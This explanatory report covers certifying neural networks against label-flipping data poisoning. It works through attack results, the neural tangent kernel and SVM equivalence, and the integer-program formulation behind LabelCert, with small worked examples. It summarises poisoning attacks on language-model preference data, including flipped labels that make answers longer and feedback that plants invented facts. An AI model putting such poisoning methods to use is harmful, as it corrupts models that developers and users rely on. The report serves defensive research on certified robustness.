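# Exact certification of neural networks against label poisoning, and why it does not yet scale

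## What label poisoning is and what an exact certificate states

Label poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model that changes the labels in its training data. A classifier such as a neural network learns from examples, each of which pairs some features (the pixels of a photograph, the words of an article) with a label that names the example's class. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its predictions fit the labels. Before training starts, the attacker changes some of the labels to other classes and leaves the features as they were. Each change is called a label flip. Training then runs as usual, and whoever runs it may not know that the labels were changed.

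An attacker could plausibly gain access to the training labels, because developers seldom label all their data themselves. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, point to crowd workers, to data scraped from the web with little checking, and to federated learning, where many parties train one model together and any of them can submit false labels.

A robustness certificate against label poisoning proves that a particular prediction would have stayed the same if an attacker had flipped any training labels, up to some number. Most certificates give a number that is safe but may be lower than the true maximum, which an exact certificate provides. The first exact certificate for neural networks was LabelCert, which Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) presented in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*.

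### What a few flipped labels can do

Lingam and colleagues used brute force to find the most damaging single label flip. They trained a graph convolutional network (GCN) on a 93-node piece of Cora-ML, a citation network whose nodes are research papers and whose classes are topics. A GCN predicts a node's class from its own features and those of its neighbours. Only 19 nodes had training labels, and each label could be changed to either of two other classes, so there were 38 flips to try. Averaged over ten ways of splitting the data, the worst flip cut test accuracy from 81.27% to 64.36%. On the Karate Club network, a smaller standard example, Sabanayagam and colleagues found a single flip that reduces a GCN's accuracy by 50%.

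These graphs are tiny, and one label in 19 is already about 5% of the training labels. But Lingam and colleagues also attacked a graph of about 169,000 papers. Accuracy was 66.90% when they flipped 5% of the training labels at random, and 48.20% when they chose the 5% with their strongest attack. Raising the share of flipped labels from 1% to 5% lowered accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point when the flips were random and by 16 points when the attack chose them. A model's tolerance of ordinary labelling mistakes is therefore a poor predictor of its tolerance of an adversary.

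The damage also depends on the learner. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that flipping 20% of the labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7 points, while a random forest never lost more than 0.75 points.

An attack can leave overall accuracy unchanged. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars in a set of about 9,600 traffic sounds. The network trained on the result classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 48 flips were 0.5% of the data but about a quarter of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. Dahme used one small network and three random seeds. The unchanged accuracy is a little odd, since a network that recognised trucks before the attack should have lost up to 2.7 points, the trucks' share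 of the data. Even so, an attack on a rare class is hard to detect from overall accuracy, because damage confined to a class that makes up a share β of the test data can lower overall accuracy by at most β.

Large language models learn partly from preference labels. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a flip swaps winner and loser. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, considered a malicious annotator who can mark answers but not edit them. They applied an existing attack meant to make models long-winded. With 5% of the preference labels flipped, average answer length grew by 25% to 163% across three models and two datasets. They then searched for smaller sets of flips with the same intended effect and needed 8% to 30% fewer, although on one dataset the answers also lengthened less.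 The models were Phi-3.5-mini and two versions of Llama 2, which are old, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. Such attacks are still possible, however. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and upvote or downvote buttons, could plant invented facts in a model trained on user feedback.

Researchers continue to propose defences against label poisoning. In *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026) flip the labels of high-risk nodes in a graph during training to make the network more robust. They describe defences against label poisoning as underexplored, with most existing methods built for accidental noise. A defence supported only by experiments has been tested only against the attacks someone thought to try. Sabanayagam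 and colleagues say they want certificates because empirical defences against label flipping have remained vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks.

### The attacker's options and the certified radius

A proof that covers every attack needs a definition of "every". Let the training set have $n$ labels, collected in a list $y$, with $K$ possible classes. The attacker may hand over any list $\tilde y$ from the set

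$$B_r(y)=\{\tilde y\in\{1,\dots,K\}^n : \|\tilde y-y\|_0\le r\},$$

where $\|\tilde y-y\|_0$ counts the positions in which the two lists differ. The number $r$ is the flip budget. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, give the budget as a count. Sabanayagam and colleagues give it as a share ε of the labelled data, rounded down to a whole number of flips. Anyone comparing results has to convert, because the same share can mean very different things: 5% of 20 labelled nodes is one flip, and 5% of the 160,800 preference pairs in the larger of Kusaka and colleagues' two datasets is 8,040.

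The set includes no altered features, deleted examples or added examples, so a certificate for label flips gives no guarantee against an attacker who can insert data.

For a test point $t$, the true certified radius is the largest budget at which no allowed labelling changes the prediction. Write $\mathcal A(X,y)(t)$ for the class that the model assigns to $t$ after training on features $X$ and labels $y$. Then

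$$r^*(t)=\max\{\,r : \mathcal A(X,\tilde y)(t)=\mathcal A(X,y)(t)\ \text{for all}\ \tilde y\in B_r(y)\,\}.$$

A radius of 4 means that no set of four or fewer label flips changes the prediction, but at least one set of five does. Most sets of five, and even a random set of fifty, might leave the prediction unchanged.

A defender who suspects poisoning can still use the certificate, even though its definition starts from clean labels, which the defender does not have. Distance between labellings is symmetric, so if the attacker made at most $r$ flips, the clean labelling lies within $r$ flips of the poisoned one. The defender can therefore compute the certificate around the poisoned labels. If the radius there is at least $r$, training on the clean labels would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error.

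### Two nested optimisations

Finding the worst attack means solving one optimisation problem inside another, which mathematicians call a bilevel problem. The attacker picks labels, and training then picks parameters in response:

$$\min_{\tilde y,\;\theta}\; L_{\text{att}}(\theta,\tilde y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y\in B_r(y),\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta',\tilde y).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the training loss, and $L_{\text{att}}$ for the attacker's objective, which is low when the attack goes well. The last condition, called the inner problem, restricts the attacker to parameters that training on $\tilde y$ would produce, since the attacker cannot set them directly. If several parameter settings minimise the training loss, this formulation lets the attacker choose the most damaging one, which is a cautious assumption for a defender.

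With two classes, coded as +1 and −1, and a single test point $t$, the attacker minimises $\operatorname{sign}(\hat p_t)\cdot p_t$, where $\hat p_t$ is the model's score for $t$ after clean training and $p_t$ is its score after poisoned training. The sign of the score gives the class. If the smallest achievable value is above zero, the score keeps its sign under every allowed labelling, so the prediction is robust at that budget. If the value is below zero, the minimising labelling $\tilde y$ is a successful attack. Sabanayagam and colleagues count a score of exactly zero as a success for the attacker.

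This is hard because evaluating a single $\tilde y$ takes a complete training run. That is feasible for 38 candidates, but with 50,000 images in ten classes, one flip gives 450,000 candidates and two flips add about 101 billion more. A researcher who only wants a strong attack can use an approximation, as Lingam and colleagues do when they replace the network with a linear model whose trained parameters have a closed formula. If an attack found this way works on the real network with five flips, the true radius is at most 4. The radius could still be smaller, because an attack with fewer flips might exist. A certificate must prove a lower limit on the radius, so it has to account for every labelling in the set, including those that nobody has tried.

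Most research on certified robustness concerns test-time attacks, also called evasion, which are easier to certify against than label poisoning. In a test-time attack, the attacker alters the input after training is over, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph. The certifier must show that $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ gives the same class for every small disturbance $\delta$, with θ fixed and known. Under label poisoning, the input $x$ is fixed but θ depends on the training labels. The certifier must show that $f_{\theta(\tilde y)}(x)$ gives the same class for every allowed $\tilde y$, where $\theta(\tilde y)$ is the result of training on those labels. Even the test-time problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases in a time that grows moderately with their size. According to Sabanayagam and colleagues, exact test-time certificates scale to about CIFAR-10,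 a standard set of small colour images. These certificates don't cover label poisoning, so a network that is provably robust to input noise can still make a prediction that depends on one false label.

### Conservative, exact and false

The difference between certificates is easiest to see on a classifier with almost no training. Suppose a model assigns each new point to class A or B by majority vote among the nine nearest training examples, and for some test point all nine are labeled A. Flipping labels cannot change which examples are nearest, because that depends only on features. After four flips among the nine, A still has a majority of five to four, but a fifth flip changes the prediction to B, so the true radius, the largest number of flips that can never change the prediction, is 4.

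A certificate of 1 for this prediction is valid, since no single flip changes it, but it is conservative, because the prediction would also survive two, three or four flips. A certificate of 4 is exact. A certificate of 5 is false, because an attacker can change the prediction with five flips. A certificate is sound if it does not exceed the true radius and complete if it does not fall short of it. An exact certificate is both. Many papers write "complete" where they mean "exact", taking soundness for granted.

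Some methods answer yes or no at a fixed budget instead of returning a radius. The two forms are equivalent because every labelling within three flips is also within four, so one can find the radius by raising the budget until the answer changes. An exact method answers "no" only when a successful attack exists, while a conservative method answers "no" whenever its proof fails, even if no attack would succeed.

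A bound for preference data shows why a conservative certificate can be loose. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a language model on pairs of answers, in the simplified case where the model scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Flipping one preference label then shifts the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the parameters, by a fixed vector of length at most 2β, where β is a constant of the training method. To make training settle on a chosen target, an attacker must cancel the clean data's gradient $g^\dagger$ at that target, which takes at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. The bound is sound and takes almost no compute. But it assumes that every flip shifts the gradient by the maximum length in exactly the useful direction, which is seldom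 true of real preference pairs, so the true minimum may be much higher. Deciding whether any set of flips reaches the target is NP-hard in general.

The same researchers later built a defence with a different type of guarantee. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) discard the K pairs whose flips could shift the gradient most, and bound how far any K flips can then move the trained model from the one that clean data would have produced. This worst-case bound does not guarantee that any particular output stays the same.

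Slack differs from model to model, so conservative certificates can't reliably show which of two architectures is more robust. Suppose network A has a true radius of 6 on some prediction and network B has a true radius of 4, but a conservative method certifies 2 for A and 3 for B. Both certificates are valid, yet they rank the networks in the wrong order. Such errors can be systematic. As Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out, the usual certificate for a voting ensemble assumes that a single flip is enough to overturn any one member's vote. This is nearly true for a fragile member but far too pessimistic for a robust one, so the method underestimates the most robust models the most. Sabanayagam and colleagues' main argument for exactness is that this variation in the tightness of incomplete certificates makes comparisons between architectures meaningless.

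Certificates and attacks together can still rank two models when the ranges they give for the models' radii do not overlap. If an attack changes A's prediction with three flips, A's radius is at most 2. A certificate of 3 for B then proves that B has the larger radius, however conservative the certificate is, but in practice the two ranges often overlap and leave the ranking undecided.

### One test point or a whole test set

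A sample-wise certificate covers the case described so far, in which the attacker targets one prediction and can choose the label flips for that test point alone. It suits a defender who worries about one particular loan application or vehicle.

Adding up sample-wise results over a whole test set overstates what the attacker can do. Suppose there are two test points and a budget of one flip. One flip changes the first prediction, a different flip changes the second, and no single flip changes both. Sample-wise, neither prediction is robust. But the network trains once, on one set of labels, so the attacker must choose one flip, and at least one prediction stays the same. A collective certificate accounts for this by using the single labelling that changes the most test predictions. It counts at least as many robust predictions as the sample-wise results do, and often more, but it doesn't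 identify which predictions will hold, because that depends on the attacker's choice.

Two percentages summarize these results. Certified ratio is the share of test predictions, right or wrong, that are provably robust at a given budget. Certified accuracy is the share that are both correct and provably robust. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 test points correctly. If 50 of those 80 predictions and 12 of the 20 wrong ones are provably robust at a budget of three flips, the certified ratio is 62% and the certified accuracy is 50%. At a budget of zero, the certified ratio is 100% for any model and the certified accuracy equals the ordinary accuracy. If the certificate is conservative, both figures are lower bounds on the true values.

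A model can achieve a high certified ratio by ignoring its training labels. A program that answers "car" to every traffic sound has a certified ratio of 100% at every budget. On test data with the same mix as Dahme's recordings, 84% of which are cars, its certified accuracy would be 84% at every budget, even though it would never identify a truck. Certified accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, can hide poor performance on rare classes, so it should be reported separately for any rare class that matters.

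### Exact about what

An exact certificate gives the true radius of the model it certifies, with no slack added by the calculation. That model may not be the network intended for use. It can be an idealised network of infinite width, a single training run with a fixed random seed, or an ensemble of models that vote. Exactness does not imply that the certified model is robust or that it closely resembles any other model.

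*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) compares a conservative certificate for a voting ensemble of graph networks with LabelCert's exact certificate for an infinitely wide network, on a two-class version of Cora-ML. With 10% of the labels flipped, the ensemble had a certified accuracy of 36.2% and the wide network 32.6%. With 5% flipped, the ensemble had 66.5% and the wide network 68.7%, but the ensemble's result varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 17.8 points) that this second gap means little. The conservative figure can be higher than the exact one because the two describe different classifiers. At 10%, the ensemble's true robustness is at least 36.2%, while the wide network's is exactly 32.6%.

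A certificate described as "exact" may not be exact by the definition used here. In an appendix, Gosch and colleagues say their method provides "exact certification" and, in the same sentence, call the tightness of the certificates an open question. Their certificate is conservative by this report's definition.

Practitioners usually try several training settings and keep the one that does best on held-out labelled data, but an attacker may have flipped some of those labels too. Lingam and colleagues found that attacks did noticeably less damage when the defender tuned the model, and more when the held-out labels were also poisoned. LabelCert treats the training settings as constants, so its certificate covers flips that change the trained parameters but not flips that would have led the developer to choose other settings.

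A complete exact certificate specifies the network, its training setup and the prediction it covers. For example, it may state that when a GCN of infinite width is trained on a specific set of 20 labelled nodes with a given loss and settings, no set of two label flips changes the prediction for a given node, but at least one set of three does. The certificate assumes infinite width because the neural tangent kernel, a similarity score between inputs, then describes the whole course of training, which makes the inner problem tractable. For a real network of finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

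## Describing training by a kernel that does not depend on the labels

LabelCert replaces training with a formula, so it does not need a new training run for every set of label flips. ScaLabelCert, the faster method that Mohgaonkar and colleagues built on it, does the same. The formula exists because an infinitely wide network learns in the same way as a kernel machine, a much simpler model that predicts by measuring how similar a new input is to each training example. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this similarity.

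### What the kernel measures

Gradient descent trains a network by many small changes to its parameters θ. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's score on input $x$. A step that raises the score of training example $j$ moves the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j)$, which lists how fast that score changes with each parameter. The same step also changes the score of any other input $i$, by an amount proportional to the inner product of the two gradients. If the inner product is large, raising the score of $j$ raises the score of $i$ as well. If it is zero, training on $j$ has no immediate effect on $i$. The NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced, is the average of this inner product over the random parameter values from which training can start:

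$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb E_\theta\big[\langle\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i),\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_j)\rangle\big].$$

For many architectures the average has a closed form, so nobody has to build a network to compute it. Take a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. According to Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, its kernel is

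$$Q(x,x')=\frac{\langle x,x'\rangle}{d}\cdot\frac{\pi-\arccos u}{\pi}+\frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{2\pi d}\sqrt{1-u^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $u$ is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. For two inputs of length $\sqrt d$, the kernel is 1 if they are identical, about 0.47 if they are 60 degrees apart, 0.16 at a right angle and 0 if they point in opposite directions. The formula contains features and no labels.

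In an ordinary network, labels nevertheless affect the similarities. With a loss ℓ and no regularisation, very small training steps change the score of an input $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'\big(f_t(x_i),y_i\big)\,\langle\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_t}(x),\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_t}(x_i)\rangle .$$

The label $y_i$ appears in $\ell'$, the slope of the loss. The inner product also depends on the labels, because it depends on the current parameters $\theta_t$, which depend on every label the network has trained on so far. A flipped label therefore changes both the target the network is trained towards and which inputs it treats as similar. The second effect disappears at infinite width.

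### Why the kernel stays fixed in a very wide network

Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers widen, the kernel at the start of training approaches a value that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial parameters. They also proved that the kernel keeps this value during training.

The reason is that a very wide network is almost a linear function of its parameters, even though it is a non-linear function of its input. The gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere, so the inner products cannot change. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, show this with a small calculation. Take a network with a single number $x$ as its input, $m$ hidden units, trainable weights $w_i$ and fixed output weights $v_i=\pm1$:

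$$f(w;x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\sigma(w_i x).$$

Each weight affects only its own unit, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, with entries $v_i\sigma''(w_ix)x^2/\sqrt m$. The curvature in any direction is at most the largest of these entries in absolute value, so it shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$. The squared length of the gradient, $\frac1m\sum_i\sigma'(w_ix)^2x^2$, is an average over the units and does not shrink as $m$ grows. A network 100 times as wide has about a tenth of the curvature and about the same gradient length.

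Liu and colleagues argue that the kernel of a wide network stays nearly constant during training because the curvature along the path the parameters take vanishes as width grows. They reject the common explanation that the parameters hardly move. Each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, but there are $m$ of them, so the total distance stays roughly constant however wide the network is. Width alone does not guarantee that the curvature vanishes. The kernel still changes if the output layer has a non-linear activation, and generally also if one narrow layer sits between the wide ones, so anyone who wants a certificate by this route has to rule out both. At any finite width the kernel still changes a little, which limits how far the certificate applies to a real network.

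### Hinge loss: a support vector machine

With the kernel fixed, the loss determines which kernel machine the network becomes. LabelCert uses the soft-margin loss, with the two classes coded as +1 and −1:

$$L(\theta,y)=\tfrac12\|W\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^n\max\big(0,\,1-y_if_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

Here $W$ is the weights of the output layer alone, so ordinary weight decay, which penalises every layer, is a different training method. The second term is the hinge loss, which is zero for an example whose score is on the correct side by at least 1 and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

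Chen and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network trained on this loss and a support vector machine (SVM) that uses the network's NTK obey the same equation throughout training, provided they start from the same output:

$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(x)=C\sum_{i\in S_t}y_i\,Q(x,x_i)\;-\;f_t(x).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of training examples still short of the margin, with $y_if_t(x_i)<1$. Each one pushes the scores of similar inputs towards its own label. The last term comes from the regularisation and draws every score towards zero. Since the equations are the same, both models end as the same classifier. To check this, Chen and colleagues trained a network 10,000 units wide on 128 handwritten zeros and ones. Its outputs stayed close to the SVM's throughout training, and the match improved with width. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) extended the equivalence to graph networks in *Provable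 Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*.

What makes the SVM useful is that its final state is the solution of a convex problem, which has no false minima in which a solver could get stuck. In its dual form, the problem assigns a weight $\alpha_i$ to each training example:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; -\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n y_iy_j\,\alpha_i\alpha_j\,Q_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

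The predicted class of a test point $t$ is then

$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}\Big).$$

The SVM scores a test point by summing the training labels, each multiplied by its example's weight and that example's similarity to the test point. Several sets of weights may solve the training problem, but they all give the same score. The SVM has no bias, a constant added to every score. Many standard SVM solvers fit a bias, which adds the constraint $\sum_i y_i\alpha_i=0$ and produces a different classifier, so users have to switch the bias off.

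An example with two training points shows how a label flip affects a prediction. Suppose each point has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other, the test point has similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 to them, both labels are +1, and $C=1$. The dual problem gives both points a weight of 2/3, so the score is $\tfrac23(0.8+0.4)=0.8$. If an attacker flips the second label, the similarities don't change, but both weights rise to the maximum of 1 and the score becomes $0.8-0.4=0.4$, which leaves the prediction unchanged. If the attacker flips the first label instead, the score is −0.4, so the certified radius is 0. A flip affects the score directly, by changing the sign of that point's term, and indirectly, because the SVM recomputes all the weights.

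### Squared loss: kernel regression

ScaLabelCert can also certify networks trained on the regularised squared loss, $\tfrac12\sum_i(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i)^2+\tfrac\lambda2\|W\|^2$. At infinite width such a network is equivalent to kernel regression, and its score has a closed form:

$$p_t=Q_t^{\top}\,(Q+\lambda I)^{-1}\,y,$$

where $Q$ holds the similarities among the training examples, $Q_t$ those between them and the test point, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without regularisation (λ = 0), the network's random initial output leaves a trace in the final one. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, therefore multiply the output by a small constant so that training starts near zero. With regularisation, the trace fades as training goes on.

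The score is a weighted sum of the labels, and the weights, $(Q+\lambda I)^{-1}Q_t$, do not depend on the labels. In the example above, with λ = 1, the weights are about 0.37 and 0.11. The clean score is 0.48, flipping the second label lowers it to 0.27, and flipping the first lowers it to −0.27. Each flip shifts the score by a fixed amount, whatever other labels the attacker flips, so with this loss there is no indirect effect to compute.

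### What C and lambda do

The constant C limits the influence of any single training example. A large C makes the model fit its training labels closely, including false ones. In the two-example case, flipping one label makes the labels contradict each other although the inputs are similar. If C is 2 or more, the SVM raises both weights from 2/3 to 2 to fit both labels. With C = 1 the weights rise only to 1, and with C = 0.5 they are 0.5 before and after the flip. ScaLabelCert is fast because it uses values of C so small that the weights are the same for every labelling.

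The regularization strength λ corresponds to 1/C in the soft-margin loss, so increasing λ has the opposite effect to increasing C. With λ near zero, kernel regression reproduces the training labels. As λ grows, the weights approach $Q_t/\lambda$, so the prediction becomes a weighted sum of the training labels, with each label weighted in proportion to its example's similarity to the test point.

Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing either setting. In an experiment on zeros and ones from MNIST, Chen and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1,000. Test accuracy fell only from 99.95% to 99.76%, while the size of input disturbance they could certify grew about 790-fold. That certificate is conservative and covers changes to the test image, so the 790-fold figure does not apply to label flips. But Gosch and colleagues report the same pattern for poisoned features on synthetic graphs, where changing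 C had little effect on accuracy and could strongly affect certified robustness.

The choice of C complicates comparisons between architectures. Sabanayagam and colleagues chose C separately for each network and dataset by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-out parts of the training data. On a two-class piece of the citation graph Citeseer, they chose 0.025 for a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network that ignores the graph, and 2.5 for a simplified graph convolution (SGC), a GCN without its non-linear activation. These values are not directly comparable, because the effect of C depends on the scale of the kernel. Doubling every similarity and halving C leaves all predictions unchanged. When one architecture gets better exact certificates than another, some of the difference may therefore come from C.

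### Why label flips allow exactness and altered features do not

Labels appear in the SVM's dual problem and prediction rule only as the signs $y_i$. The attacker therefore chooses signs $\tilde y_i$ within the flip budget, together with weights that solve the dual problem for those signs. The certifier computes the kernel once and treats its entries as constants.

The problem contains products of unknowns, such as $\tilde y_i\alpha_i$, which usually make an optimisation problem hard to solve exactly. Here $\tilde y_i$ can only be $+1$ or $-1$, so the product is either $\alpha_i$ or $-\alpha_i$. Both are linear, so an integer program can represent the product without approximation.

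This advantage disappears when the attacker can alter features. QPCert, the method of Gosch and colleagues, certifies wide networks against an attacker who can change the features of certain training nodes, each by at most a distance δ. It uses the same kernel, SVM and dual problem, but the kernel is computed from the features, so its entries are now unknowns too. The problem therefore contains products $\alpha_j\tilde Q_{ij}$ in which both factors vary continuously, and no finite list of cases covers them.

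QPCert therefore works with a simpler problem. It first computes a lower limit $Q^L_{ij}$ and an upper limit $Q^U_{ij}$ for every kernel entry that the attacker could bring about. Then it replaces each product by a new variable $Z_{ij}$, with

$$\alpha_jQ^L_{ij}\;\le\; Z_{ij}\;\le\;\alpha_jQ^U_{ij}.$$

This lets every similarity vary independently within its limits. Similarities between real features can't do so, because moving one example closer to a second usually changes its similarity to a third, and the similarity of $i$ to $j$ must equal that of $j$ to $i$. The simpler problem enforces neither condition, so the solver may find a damaging kernel that no set of features could produce. A prediction is safe if no kernel within the limits can change it. QPCert is conservative because it can fail to certify a prediction that no real attacker could change.

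To see how much this weakens the certificate, Gosch and colleagues attacked the same models with a gradient-based method. The certificate came close to the attack's results at small δ, but the gap widened as δ grew. For networks with linear activations, such as SGC, the bounds on individual kernel entries are as tight as possible, but the certificate still allows combinations of entries that no permitted perturbation could produce. The researchers suspect that SGC's high certified robustness may partly reflect this tighter certificate.

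Label certificates have a related weakness, because the kernel is independent of the labels only if the features are. If a developer trained an image network on the labelled data and certified a kernel SVM on its internal representations, flipping a label would change those features and make the certificate false. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this by extracting features with RotNet and SimCLR, which learn without labels. RotNet learns by recognising how far an image has been rotated, and SimCLR learns by matching altered copies of the same image.

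### The user's choices at this step

The certificates cover fewer losses than the equivalence does. Chen and colleagues show that a wide network trained on the logistic loss, a common choice for classification, also corresponds to a kernel machine, regularised logistic regression. But the conditions that define its solution contain exponentials, which a linear program can't express exactly. LabelCert covers the hinge loss, and ScaLabelCert covers the squared loss and the hinge loss with a small C. A developer whose network uses the logistic loss would have to retrain it with one of these losses to certify it.

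Architecture and type of data enter only through the kernel. For one hidden layer, Gosch and colleagues write the kernels of several common networks in a single form,

$$Q=M(\Sigma\odot\dot E)M^{\top}+MEM^{\top},$$

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. In a GCN, $M$ is the normalised table of links $S$, and $\Sigma=SXX^{\top}S^{\top}$ compares features after each node has averaged them with its neighbours'. In an MLP, $M$ is the identity and $\Sigma=XX^{\top}+1$, with 1 added to every entry. $E$ and $\dot E$ apply fixed functions to Σ that depend on the activation. The rest of the certificate is the same for graphs, images and tables, and Sabanayagam and colleagues also apply theirs to $XX^{\top}$ itself, which certifies an ordinary linear SVM with no neural network involved.

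An infinitely wide network can therefore be a very simple classifier. For CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues feed SimCLR features into a wide network with one hidden layer and no non-linear activation. In the formula above, $E$ equals Σ and every entry of $\dot E$ is 1, so the kernel is $2(XX^{\top}+1)$. Up to constants, this is the inner product of the features, so the certified model classifies like a linear model on SimCLR features.

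More elaborate kernels take more computation. A kernel for $n$ training examples has about $n^2/2$ distinct entries, or 1.25 billion for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. For fully connected networks, a short formula gives each entry. For a convolutional network with pooling, Arora and colleagues compare every pixel position in one image with every position in the other, which for 32 by 32 images takes about a million comparisons per layer for each pair of images. They computed this kernel exactly for all of CIFAR-10. With 11 layers it reached 77.43% accuracy, against 82.92% for a finite network of the same design. Both figures date from 2019 and exclude standard aids such as data augmentation, but they indicate how much accuracy a user may lose by replacing a finite network with its infinite version.

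Kernel regression needs the full kernel matrix over the training examples because its formula inverts that matrix, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran it on an undivided training set only for a two-digit version of MNIST. An SVM with a sufficiently small C needs only the similarities between the test point and the training examples, which is 50,000 numbers per test image on CIFAR-10. LabelCert, like kernel regression, needs the full matrix, but it handles at most a few hundred labelled examples, and at that size solving the integer program takes far longer than computing the kernel.

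## Writing the attacker's choice and the training as one integer program

Once the kernel is fixed, the only unknowns are the labels the attacker chooses and the weights the SVM computes from them. LabelCert puts both into one mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can find the optimum of such a program and prove that no better solution exists. Sabanayagam and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial solver.

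Let $m$ be the number of labelled training examples, which on a graph is usually far smaller than the number of nodes. With two classes and a budget of $r$ flips, the attacker's problem for a test point $t$ is

$$\min_{\tilde y,\,\alpha}\;\operatorname{sign}(\hat p_t)\cdot p_t,\quad\text{where}\quad p_t=\sum_i Q_{ti}\,\tilde y_i\,\alpha_i,\quad \tilde y\in B_r(y)\ \text{and}\ \alpha\ \text{solves the SVM dual for}\ \tilde y .$$

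The optimum is the lowest score the attacker can reach, measured in the direction of the clean prediction. A MILP solver can't handle this form because some unknowns are multiplied together and one constraint is itself an optimisation problem. LabelCert rewrites both as linear constraints with the same solutions.

### Replacing training by its optimality conditions

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are a set of equations and inequalities that hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. For the SVM dual, they introduce two extra numbers per training example, $u_i\ge 0$ and $v_i\ge 0$, and require $0\le\alpha_i\le C$ together with

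$$\tilde y_i\sum_{j=1}^m \tilde y_j\,\alpha_j\,Q_{ij}=1+u_i-v_i,\qquad u_i\,\alpha_i=0,\qquad v_i\,(C-\alpha_i)=0 .$$

The left side of the first equation (the stationarity condition) is the example's margin, which is its score multiplied by its label. So $u_i$ is the amount by which the margin exceeds 1, and $v_i$ is the amount by which it falls short of 1. The other two equations, the complementary slackness conditions, link these amounts to the example's weight. An example with a margin above 1 must have weight 0, and an example with a margin below 1 must have the maximum weight $C$. If the weight is strictly between 0 and $C$, the margin must be exactly 1.

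In a small example, three training points each have a self-similarity of 1. Points 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, point 3 has a similarity of 0 to both, all labels are +1, and $C=1$. The test point's similarities to points 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. With clean labels, the weights 5/9, 5/9 and 1 satisfy the conditions because they make every margin exactly 1. The test score is $\tfrac59(0.9+0.4)+0.4\approx1.12$.

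If the attacker flips label 1, points 1 and 2 have opposite labels despite being similar, so each lowers the other's margin. Raising both margins to 1 would take weights of 5, but the limit is 1, so both weights stop there. Both margins are then $1-0.8=0.2$, and $v_1=v_2=0.8$. The test score becomes $-0.9+0.4+0.4=-0.1$, so one flip changes the prediction and the certified radius is 0.

| Flipped label | Weights after retraining | Score after retraining | Score with the clean weights |
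|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5/9, 5/9, 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5/9, 5/9, 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

A shortcut that kept the clean weights and changed only the signs would give a positive score for every flip of a single label, so it would wrongly certify the prediction at a budget of one. It also errs in the other direction, giving a score lower than the true one for label 2. A certifier therefore can't treat the shortcut as a safe approximation, and the program has to include the retraining.

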